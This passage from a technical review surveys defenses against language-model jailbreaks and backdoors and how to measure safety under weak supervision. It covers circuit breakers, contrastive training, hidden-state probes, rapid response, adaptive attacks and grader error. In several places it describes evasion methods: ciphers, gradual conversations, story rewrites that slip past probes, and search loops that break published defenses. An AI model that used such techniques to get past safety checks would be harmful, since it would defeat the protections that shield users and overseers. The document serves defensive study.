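The method also weakened backdoors that made five Llama models give harmful answers, even though the researchers trained as if they did not know the triggers. With one trigger present, the average safety score from a reward model was −12.9 before treatment, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after preference training with latent attacks. This fits the argument about shared hidden states, since the trigger and the latent attack presumably lead to similar harmful content. Casper and colleagues saw the opposite under some settings, so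 developers would need to check the result on a backdoor they know.

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) narrows the search by suppressing the numbers in a hidden state that matter most for safety, on the theory that disguised requests succeed by removing the features that lead to a refusal.

### Contrastive training

Circuit breakers move harmful states away from their original positions, but the loss doesn't control where they end up. The states for two harmful texts could end up far apart, or one could land among the states for harmless texts. Contrastive training constrains where states end up by pulling those of similar examples together and pushing those of different examples apart.

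Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, used a triplet loss, which compares two distances. Let $h_h$ and $h'_h$ be the old and new hidden states of a harmful text, $h_b$ and $h'_b$ those of a harmless one, and $\hat{h}'$ the average new state of the harmful texts in the batch. With $d$ as a distance, the two main terms are:

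$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ d(h'_h, \hat{h}') - d(h'_h, h_h) + m_h\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \max\big(0,\ d(h'_b, h_b) - d(h'_b, \hat{h}') + m_b\big)$$

The first term gathers harmful states into one cluster away from their old positions. The second keeps each harmless state near its old position and away from that cluster. The margins $m_h$ and $m_b$ set the minimum difference between the two distances in each term. If a harmful state is 2 units from the cluster's center and 5 from its old position, and the margin is 4, the loss is $2 - 5 + 4 = 1$, so training continues. A third term keeps the next-token distribution on harmless text close to the original.

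A second version combines contrastive and latent adversarial training. A small added network learns to alter the hidden states so that the model gives harmful answers, and training then applies the triplet loss to the altered states.

Simko and colleagues used 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless examples. The harmful ones included many existing jailbreaks, so this is a less strict test of transfer than that of Zou and colleagues, but the examples did not come from the attacks in the test. They compared their Llama 3 8B models with circuit breakers and RepBend, a related method that also pulls harmful states together:

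| Attack and grader | Original | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet | Triplet with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, HarmBench | 31.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Stronger GCG, HarmBench | 52.5% | 13.8% | 11.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Input vectors, HarmBench | 100.0% | 90.2% | 73.2% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Input vectors, StrongREJECT | 90.2% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 4.9% |

Zou and colleagues had measured a 9.6% success rate for input-vector attacks on the same circuit-breaker model, also with HarmBench's grader. Simko and colleagues got 90.2% by trying six settings of the attack on each request and keeping the most harmful result. The HarmBench and StrongREJECT graders also give different results. HarmBench's grader often counts an answer as harmful because of its opening words, even if the rest is the nonsense these defenses are supposed to produce. The StrongREJECT figures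 are probably closer to the real danger. The GCG tests covered 80 requests, so zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of almost 4%.

The triplet models lost little general ability. They scored 74.3% and 74.9% on school mathematics, compared with 75.4% for the original model and 49.1% for RepBend. These tests do not measure how often the models refuse harmless requests. Results were worse on Mistral than on Llama, though still better than with circuit breakers.

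The same paper comes close to measuring the assumption behind all of these methods. Simko and colleagues disguised 159 harmful examples with random capital letters and translations into five languages. They then compared how far training had moved the hidden states of the disguised version $a$ and the plain version:

$$\text{ratio} = \min_a \frac{d(h'_a, h_a)}{d(h'_h, h_h)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that training moved the hidden states as far for the least affected disguise as for the plain text, and 0 means that it did not move them at all for at least one disguise. The ratio averaged 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for both triplet models, so most but not all of the effect of training carries over to these disguises. The measure covers only simple disguises, and a large movement of the hidden states does not by itself make the answer safe.

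Other researchers use contrastive losses without retraining the model. *SafeInt* (2025) adjusts the hidden states of jailbreak prompts as the model runs, so that they resemble those of plainly unsafe requests, which the model already refuses. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trains a separate text encoder to place harmful prompts near each other and away from harmless ones. That encoder does not take the protected model's hidden states as input, so it cannot use the information about a prompt that the larger model encodes in them.

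### Classifiers that read hidden states

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize harmful content from the model's hidden states. When the probe's score is too high, the software stops the answer. Zou and colleagues trained probes on their circuit-breaker data to compare the two defenses. Averaged over five test conditions, attack success on Mistral was 80.6% with no defense, 19.0% with a linear probe, 14.3% with a small neural network probe and 11.2% with circuit breakers. All three defenses refused about the same share of harmless requests. The attackers did not know about the probes, so the comparison may make the probes look more effective than they are.

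Anthropic now uses probes in a much larger system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a defense against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their probe computes a score $z_t$ at each token from the hidden states of all layers of the model it protects, and averages it over 16 tokens to get $\bar{z}_t$. The training labels cover whole conversations, however, and most of a harmful conversation may be innocent. Training every token to predict "harmful" would punish the probe for being right about the innocent parts. The loss therefore gives each position the weight:

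$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\bar{z}_k)}$$

If a harmful conversation has only two positions, with scores of −4 and 3, the second gets 99.9% of the weight, so the probe can score the first as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalizes even one false alarm.

The labels were probabilities from another classifier, which Anthropic had built by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4, the model being protected. This is weak supervision in the broad sense, although the labels did not come from a weaker model. Labels taken directly from the process that generated the conversations worked about as well, and using more than a quarter of the training data did not improve results.

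Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks by people whose attempts were not in the training data. About 1.4% succeeded when the threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The test held out people rather than attack families, so the training data may have included some of the same techniques. Combining the probe with a separate text classifier worked better than either alone because the two tended to make different mistakes.

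The final system runs the probe on all traffic and calls the second classifier only for traffic the probe marks as suspicious. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's earlier system had refused 0.38%.

People paid to break the new system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight test questions in substantial detail. No attack got it to answer all eight. Testers of the previous system found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably more robust, but a single discovery is too little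 evidence to say by how much.

### Which shifts the probes survive

Google DeepMind studied unfamiliar data more systematically. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks from the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training covered short attacks and conversations with several turns. It did not cover very long inputs, known jailbreaks or attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The table shows how often each classifier made a mistake:

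| Test data | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long inputs with an attack, missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security requests, flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

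The linear probe failed on long inputs because it averages over all tokens. If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 and 9,900 harmless ones each score −1, the average is −0.89 and the probe does not flag the input. The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest, which is 10 in this example. This change fixed the failure without any long training examples. Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

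No such fix worked for the stories. The selected probe missed over two fifths of them. Another way of computing the final score cut the miss rate to 23.0% but raised the share of harmless security requests the probe flagged from 6.7% to 12.8%. One probe missed only 3.9% of them but flagged 44% of ordinary long inputs. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

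These probes read only the user's prompt, which may explain part of the problem. The argument for shared hidden states applies best while a model is writing a harmful answer, and at the end of a disguised prompt the model has not started its answer. Anthropic's probe also reads the answer as the model writes it. But the two teams tested different subjects and attacks, so their results don't establish how much this difference matters.

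Using the probe for most prompts and sending the roughly 8% it was unsure about to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either classifier alone. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

### How few labeled attacks are enough

A direct test of transfer trains a defense on one family of attacks and tests it on others. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports such a test for a defense that learns which attention heads to strengthen or weaken. The developers trained it on three kinds of harmful prompt together, then on each kind alone:

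| Harmful prompts in training | Attacks rejected, average | Harmless prompts answered | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, human-written jailbreaks and GCG | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |
| Plain only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| GCG only | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |

Training on plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, worked almost exactly as well as training on all three kinds. This is some of the best evidence for the shared-content argument. However, an average can hide one family of attacks that gets through. Refusing about a tenth of the requests in an over-refusal test would also annoy many users.

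Other detectors need no labeled jailbreaks either. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes one built only from harmless prompts and undisguised harmful ones. For models that also read images, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that an existing detector worked on some attack types but weakened on others it had not seen, while a method that looks for inputs unlike normal ones held up on all of them. Detectors may handle new harmful goals more easily than new disguises. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) found that its detector usually lost little accuracy on harmful goals missing from its calibration data.

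The number of examples matters as well as their variety. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognize spam and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Training on 1,750 normal emails, rather than only as many as there were spam emails, raised this chance by an average of 4.5 percentage points. On text messages, a new distribution for the probes, the extra normal emails raised it by only 1.2 points and slightly reduced the amount of spam caught at a strict threshold.

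Using GPT-4o-mini to double the number of positive examples helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Using it to multiply them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated text.

### Rapid response

Instead of trying to block every future attack, developers can watch for new ones and adapt quickly. Peng and colleagues tested this with six attack strategies, such as encoding a request in a cipher or gradually leading a conversation toward a forbidden topic. Their best method works like this:

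1. Observe one successful example of each strategy.
2. Have a language model write up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, each aimed at a different harmful request.
3. Fine-tune a guard model, which reads prompts before they reach the chatbot, on the imitations and on harmless prompts.
4. Set the guard's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

Averaged over three chatbots, this cut the success rate of the observed strategies by 99.6% and that of new variants of the same strategies by 93.6%. The average success rate over both kinds of test was 12% without the imitations, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

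The variants belonged to the same attack families as the training examples. For ciphers, the guard was trained on examples in Caesar cipher or number codes and then tested on Morse code. The guard also takes text as input rather than the chatbot's hidden states, so its success is not direct evidence about shared representations. The defense closest to a probe, a simple classifier on vectors from a separate text encoder, did noticeably worse on the variants than the fine-tuned guard.

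The 1,000 imitations helped here, whereas a tenfold increase hurt Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had already learned a lot about harmful text, and they spread their imitations over many different requests. Either difference could explain the opposite results.

Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the new attack. It suits misuse that takes many conversations to do damage, since the developers have time to react. It is inadequate when one answer is enough to cause a disaster, because the first successful attack could do the damage before they react.

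### When the idea fails

All of these methods except rapid response depend on new attacks producing hidden states similar to those in the training data. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) found that disguising prompts can weaken this similarity. A linear classifier on hidden states was much worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts when both were disguised. If a model's hidden states do not represent a disguised request as harmful, a probe on them has little to detect. This may be how the stories got past Google's probes, although Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized many of them when asked to classify the text.

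The other danger is that a few labeled attacks share a surface feature. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state matter: the first measures harm, and the second measures whether the prompt ends in a strange string. All the labeled attacks are at $(1, 3)$ and all the harmless prompts at $(0, 0)$. A common way to build a probe uses the difference between the two averages, which here gives the score:

$$1 \times \text{harm} + 3 \times \text{string}$$

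The attacks score 10 and the harmless prompts 0, so a threshold of 5 separates them perfectly. A harmful request without the string, at $(1, 0)$, scores 1, so the probe misses it. A harmless prompt that ends in a strange string, at $(0, 3)$, scores 9, so the probe flags it. Training the probe on plain harmful requests and harmless prompts with strange endings would help. More attacks of the same kind would not, but a weak supervisor that recognizes only one style of attack would supply those.

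Test data can have the same flaw. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that in one public collection of jailbreaks, every prompt contains the same underlying request and mainly the added string varies. A detector could score perfectly on it by memorizing that one request. The paper therefore replaces the collection with 850 different requests in the same attack format, and also tests those requests without the added string. A detector that catches a request only when the string is present has probably learned to recognize the string, and will miss attacks that work without it.

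## Measuring recovered safety under distribution shift and attack

A badly chosen test set can make a detector or a model trained to refuse look much better than it is. Researchers who study weak supervision also need to know how much of a student's failure comes from the weak labels, and they can only find out by testing several models under the same conditions.

### The procedure

A full test of recovered safety would go as follows:

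1. Pick a small model as the weak supervisor, and a larger pretrained model that does not already refuse harmful requests.
2. Before training, set aside whole datasets and whole families of attacks, such as every attack that uses a cipher.
3. Train one copy of the larger model as the student and another as the ceiling model. Use the same prompts and settings for both, and repeat with several random seeds.
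4. Attack the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model separately, with the same number of attempts and the same computing budget for each.
5. Grade each answer by whether it would help someone do harm, and have people check a sample of the grades.
6. Measure how often each model refuses harmless requests, and how much general ability it has lost.
7. Report every model's attack success rate with a confidence interval, and only then calculate how much safety the student recovered.

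The larger model should start without refusals, because refusals left over from earlier safety training could otherwise be attributed to the weak labels. Saha and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on 15,582 harmful questions and answers, which removed the refusals and changed scores on general benchmarks by about 1% on average. What a model learned in pretraining is harder to remove. Burns and colleagues warn that pretraining text contains a lot of implicit human supervision, which may make good behavior artificially easy to elicit in experiments like theirs.

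Experiments need several seeds because chance has a large effect on safety. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 150 small language models. They measured how often each one failed to refuse a jailbreak prompt, then split the variation between models by cause. The order of the examples in safety training accounted for 19% of it, and the pretraining run for another 32%. These estimates are rough (the first could be anywhere from 11% to 37%). Still, a researcher who trains only one student and one ceiling model could easily mistake this chance variation for an effect of the labels.

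Researchers should also hold out part of the test until development is finished. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, so they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. Researchers testing jailbreaks should also check the training data for overlap with the benchmark. Chang and colleagues had to drop some benchmark prompts because the public safety data they trained on included jailbreaks collected from the internet.

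*Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) tests 15 families of attack that were absent from training, plus two attacks that adapt to the model. It measures over-refusal on 1,319 harmless requests about sensitive subjects and on the 250 safe prompts in another test. It also measures general ability on 14,042 knowledge questions and 1,319 mathematics problems.

The ability tests matter more than usual when the teacher is weak. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned safety from the written reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the larger model's general usefulness fell by 48% to 57%, a loss that few people would accept in exchange for safer behavior.

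If the student is a reward model, it also needs testing in use. Le and colleagues had their reward models pick the better of two answers and the best of four. One ordinary student chose correctly in 76.4% of pairs but found the best of four only 53.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and 25%, so the student is still useful, but an attacker or a reinforcement learning run can choose from far more than four answers.

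### How PGR misleads

PGR divides the student's gain over its supervisor by the gap between supervisor and ceiling model, so it stops making sense when that gap is tiny, zero or negative. All three happened with the Qwen reward models of Le and colleagues. They printed PGR only for tests on the training dataset, but the same formula gives values for the other datasets:

| Trained on, tested on | Method | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student | PGR |
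|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, same | Ordinary | 87.97 | 88.05 | 88.79 | 1,025% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, same | SEAM | 87.97 | 88.05 | 91.33 | 4,200% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, RAIL | Ordinary | 81.50 | 81.50 | 83.35 | undefined |
| HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful | Ordinary | 59.43 | 58.40 | 59.39 | 4% |
| HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful | ANCHOR | 59.43 | 58.40 | 56.82 | 253% |

In the top row, the student gained 0.82 points, and the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model was 0.08 points. Both models' accuracies varied by more than 0.4 points between training runs, so this gap, the denominator of PGR, is mostly noise. If the ceiling model had scored 0.3 points higher, the same student would have had a PGR of 216%.

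The last two rows are worse because PGR ranks the students in the wrong order. The ceiling model was less accurate than the supervisor, so a student that fell below the supervisor got a positive score, from a negative gain divided by a negative gap. The ordinary student nearly matched its supervisor and scored 4%, while the ANCHOR student, the least accurate model in the comparison, scored 253%.

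PGR can also fall when the student improves. Ye and colleagues tried replacing their single GPT-2 supervisor with several that voted on each label. The student's score at recognizing unsafe prompts rose from 0.750 to 0.754, but the supervisors' score rose too, from 0.725 to 0.731, and PGR dropped from 0.181 to 0.174. Someone who cared only about the finished model would prefer the voting version. (The differences are small enough that it may not matter.)

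PGR is still useful when the gap is several times larger than the variation between training runs. But papers should report it with the three scores used to calculate it, because readers can't reconstruct them from the ratio.

### A version based on attack success

PGR normally uses accuracy, where higher is better. For safety under attack, lower is better, so the signs change. Let $A$ be the attack success rate against each model. The share of safety recovered is:

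$$R = \frac{A_{\text{weak}} - A_{\text{student}}}{A_{\text{weak}} - A_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. A team tests its three models on a fixed list of jailbreak prompts, then attacks each one adaptively:

| Test | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Safety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 40% | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Adaptive attack | 90% | 85% | 60% | 17% |

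On the fixed prompts, the student recovers 20 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling. Under adaptive attack, the gap is again 30 points, but the student recovers only 5. The fixed-prompt result alone would suggest that weak labels provide two thirds of the benefit of correct ones, but under adaptive attack they provide about a sixth.

Unlike $R$, the raw rates show how much of the failure comes from the labels and how much from the training method. Under adaptive attack, the student fails 25 percentage points more often than the ceiling model, so better labels would help. But the ceiling model still fails 60% of the time, and better labels would not fix that, so most of this team's problem lies in its training method.

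A high $R$ also does not mean that a model is safe. Harmful-answer rates of 40%, 20% and 10% give an $R$ of 67%, and so do rates of 4%, 2% and 1%, but the student in the first case gives harmful answers ten times as often.

Like the attack success rate, $R$ should be reported with a measure of over-refusal. On the fixed prompts above, a student that refused everything would have an $R$ of 133% of the ceiling model's safety. Where developers can adjust how readily a system refuses, as with a classifier's threshold, it is better to set all the systems to refuse the same share of harmless requests before attacking them.

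A small supervisor may resist an attack only because it is too limited to understand it, as GPT-3.5 Turbo apparently did with encoded requests, and this can make $R$ misleading. Suppose attackers succeed 3% of the time against such a supervisor, 30% against the student and 20% against the ceiling model. Then $R$ is $(3-30)/(3-20)$, or 159%, although the student is the least safe of the three.

One way around this is to use a different starting point, the large model before any safety training. If attackers succeed against that model 95% of the time, the result is:

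$$\frac{95 - 30}{95 - 20} \approx 87\%$$

This measures how much of the benefit of training on correct labels the student got from training on weak ones. It no longer shows whether the student surpassed its supervisor, but that is arguably less important for safety because the supervisor is not the model people will use.

### Why fixed lists of attacks flatter a model

A fixed attack list consists of prompts that worked on another model in the past. Developers may have trained on those prompts or similar ones. Even if they did not, the most effective prompts often differ between models.

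Chang and colleagues measured this with unusual care. They started with language models of 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 different collections of text, with three separate pretraining runs for each collection. Every model then received the same safety training, twice, with the examples in a different order. The researchers sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how strongly the pattern of failures correlated between models:

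- 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run.
- 0.811 for two models from different runs on the same text.
- 0.779 for two models pretrained on different text.

Repeating the pretraining with a new random seed changed which jailbreaks worked, and changing the text as well made only a little more difference. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same text. It did so in 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of the safety examples.

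In weak-to-strong experiments, the student and the ceiling model start from the same pretrained model, so a shared attack list may be roughly fair to both, although they differ in their training labels as well as the order of their examples. The supervisor comes from a different pretraining run. A list developed on either the student or the supervisor could therefore understate how vulnerable the other is, and $R$ depends on both.

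Old jailbreaks still carry over quite well on average. The tenth of prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another run on the same text about 93% as often. The result is also limited because the models were tiny by current standards, and Chang and colleagues counted any coherent answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack, whether or not it was harmful. Even so, attackers can search for the prompt that works best against a particular model instead of using an average one.

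Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The team checked the successful attacks by hand. Two defenses let through as little as 1% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark but over 95% of the adaptive ones. Circuit breakers, which had held up well against the attacks in their original tests, failed on every request.

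The attacks were not especially new. Most of them follow a simple loop in which a program generates prompts, tests them on the defended model, and uses the results to generate better ones. The team adjusted this loop to each defense and ran it with a lot of computing power. Knowing how a defense works also helped. The attack on a defense that runs the model twice and compares the results succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

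More than 500 people in an online competition collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them. This suggests that a defense that withstands automated attacks may still fail against attacks from the public. It isn't evidence that a typical person beats the search, because it compares a crowd with a single program.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses, ten of them against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user. Only two of the defenses were for jailbreaks, so the study provides less evidence about trained refusals than its headline result suggests, though both of those defenses failed at least 96% of the time.

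Their approach also needs a change before it can measure recovered safety. They set no tight limit on the attacker's resources because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all. With enough effort, the supervisor, student and ceiling model might all fail 100% of the time, and $R$ would be zero divided by zero. To compare the three, testers have to give each model the same fixed attack budget, and preferably repeat the test at several budgets.

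### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend a bigger budget is to try again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is:

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Applied to the invented rates of 40%, 20% and 10%, the formula gives:

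| Attempts | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Safety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 67% |
| 5 | 92.2% | 67.2% | 41.0% | 49% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 89.3% | 65.1% | 30% |
| 20 | 100.0% | 98.8% | 87.8% | 9% |

The models are the same in every row. Recovered safety falls from 67% to 9% only because the attacker makes more attempts, so $R$ is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The average number of attempts an attacker needs to succeed, $1/p$, is a more stable measure. It is 2.5 for the supervisor, 5 for the student and 10 for the ceiling model, so training on weak labels doubled the number of attempts needed relative to the supervisor, and correct labels would have quadrupled it.

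However, independence is a strong assumption. The student's 20% could mean that every request succeeds one time in five, so nearly all of them will succeed eventually, or that a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the rate stays at 20% however many times the attacker tries. Because $1-(1-p)^k$ is concave in $p$, putting the average rate into the formula gives too high an answer whenever some requests are easier than others. By contrast, an attacker who learns from each failure raises the true rate.

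It is better to measure the effect than to assume it. If a tester samples $n$ answers to a request and $c$ of them are harmful, the chance that $k$ answers picked from that sample include a harmful one is:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If one in 20 answers to a request is harmful, the chance of getting a harmful answer in five attempts is 25%. Averaging this chance over all requests accounts for some being easier than others. This method does not work for tests that always take the model's most likely next token, as Saha and colleagues did, because every attempt would give the same answer.

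Which training method looks safer can depend on whether attacks are measured by their average success rate or by whether any of several attempts succeeds. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a new method with an earlier one on 159 kinds of harmful request. With human-written jailbreaks, at least one attempt succeeded for 90.6% of the requests against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the earlier method, and for 61.6% with the new one. On a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the new method also reduced the number of requests that could be broken at least once, but the average success rate went up, so the requests that were still vulnerable must have become easier to exploit.

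The better measure depends on the harm. If one set of weapon instructions is enough for a disaster, the chance of at least one success matters most. For insults or spam, where the damage grows with the number of bad answers, the average is more informative.

### Errors in grading

When there are thousands of answers to grade, another model usually decides which are harmful. Detecting refusals is a poor substitute for judging harm, since a model can fail to refuse and still write nothing useful to an attacker. The choice of grader also matters a lot, as Simko and colleagues' two very different results for circuit breakers showed.

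*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked graders against 596 answers that people had already classified. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models used as judges were mostly right when they flagged an answer, but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. Given the same 100 harmful answers, one judge would therefore report about 6 successful attacks and another about 65.

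The effect of such errors depends on how common harmful answers are. If $h$ is the true share of harmful answers, $f_p$ the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged and $f_n$ the share of harmful answers missed, the measured rate is:

$$h(1-f_n) + (1-h)f_p$$

The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a public comparison of how well released models resist misuse, reports error rates for its three automated graders. On 600 answers labeled by people, the graders together wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, including 33% of those in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. At the overall error rates, a model that gives harmful answers half the time would appear to do so 39% of the time. A model that does so 2% of the time would appear to do so 3.8% of the time, and about 60% of the flagged answers in this second case would be false alarms. Graders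 this accurate therefore understate the failure rate of unsafe models and overstate that of safe ones. When failures are rare, people should read every flagged answer.

If the grader makes errors at the same rates on all three models, every difference in measured attack success rate between models shrinks by the same factor, $1 - f_n - f_p$. This factor cancels in the ratio, so $R$ is still correct even though the measured attack success rates are not.

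Judges' error rates probably differ between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that judges' reliability depends on the combination of attack and model, and that they distinguish harmful from harmless answers poorly across the attacks it tested. Refusal training may produce the kind of answers that fool them. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, a large part of the errors that harmless-looking framing caused in chat-model judges came from putting one refusal sentence before a harmful answer. Such framing had little effect on the classifier, but an attack that used the classifier's parameters reversed 21 of 30 confident and correct verdicts.

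Shallow safety training that teaches a student only to open with a refusal can look like a partial success of weak supervision. If attackers succeed against both student and supervisor 40% of the time and against the ceiling model 10% of the time, the true $R$ is zero. But if half of the student's harmful answers begin with a refusal sentence and the grader misses 60% of those, the student's measured attack success rate is 28% and $R$ appears to be 40%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that the choice of evaluator affects how much robustness a defense seems to add, as well as how strong the attacks seem.

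Testing with a grader that helped label the training data is especially risky, because the student may have learned to make errors that the grader misses. Saha and colleagues avoided this by using different evaluators for training and testing, and they also had people score some answers. In the human evaluation, their method scored 7.94% higher on safety than training on human-labeled data, a smaller lead than in the automated tests. The scales differ, so the drop may mean nothing, but it is reassuring that both evaluations favor the method.

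Human labels are also imperfect. In the audit by Chang and colleagues, two people each labeled 1,200 answers as refusals or not. Their agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and refusal is easier to judge than harm.

### Confidence intervals when failures are rare

A well-trained model may not fail once in a whole test. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

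$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero failures in 300 trials is compatible with a failure rate of 1%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Many papers compute confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the test results and measures how much the average varies between them. If the results contain no failures, the samples won't either, so the interval runs from zero to zero and greatly understates the uncertainty. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), which sampled up to five answers per prompt, warns that a related problem arises as models become safer, because harmful answers become so scarce that the estimates grow unstable.

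The trials also have to be independent. Twenty answers to each of 15 requests make 300 answers, but not 300 independent trials, because a model that handles one request badly may do so all 20 times. Testers should treat the request as the unit, as Chang and colleagues did when they calculated their intervals. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, not to new methods an attacker might find.

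Estimating a ratio such as $R$ takes even more data than estimating a single rate. In the invented adaptive attack, the rates were 90%, 85% and 60%. If the team used 200 separate requests for each model, the 5-point difference between supervisor and student would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Even if the 30-point gap were known exactly, $R$ could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 38%. Using the same requests for all three models would usually narrow this range, because the models would share some of the random variation. Testers can also use more requests, but they need four times as many to halve the margin.

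### The missing experiment

Public leaderboards cannot measure how much safety weak supervision recovers, because they have no ceiling models for comparison. The *AI Security Leaderboard* can only identify which released models have weak safeguards. In its preliminary tests, attacks had substantial success against two models, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

No study appears to have trained a model to refuse on a weaker model's labels, compared it with a ceiling model, and then attacked both adaptively. Several studies have done part of this. Ye and colleagues had all three models but did not attack them. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested text classifiers on a fixed set of altered inputs. They made the comparison fairer by training the ceiling model with different amounts of robustness training and keeping the version with the best balance between robustness and accuracy.

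Saha and colleagues used adaptive attacks in training, but their final tests used fixed datasets. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* trains larger student models with small teachers and reports attack success rates. It finds that a bigger or more capable teacher does not always produce a safer student, so it is worth trying more than one supervisor.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes models that learned from feedback during pretraining and then underwent ten rounds of attack by another model, which searched for prompts that led to offensive replies, leaked personal information or badly formatted code. Most of the models trained with feedback resisted these attacks much better than ordinary models, by up to a factor of ten on offensive replies and personal information. But their failures kept increasing from round to round, with no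 clear leveling off by the tenth, so a test that stopped after one round would have overstated the robustness of all of them.

Whoever runs the missing experiment should also record how confident the supervisor was in each label. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) looks separately at cases where the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor was unsure, which overall accuracy hides. If attacks succeed mostly on the kinds of request the supervisor found difficult, improving the labels for those requests would be the obvious first step. If attacks succeed just as often on requests where the supervisor was confident and correct, the labels are probably not the main problem.
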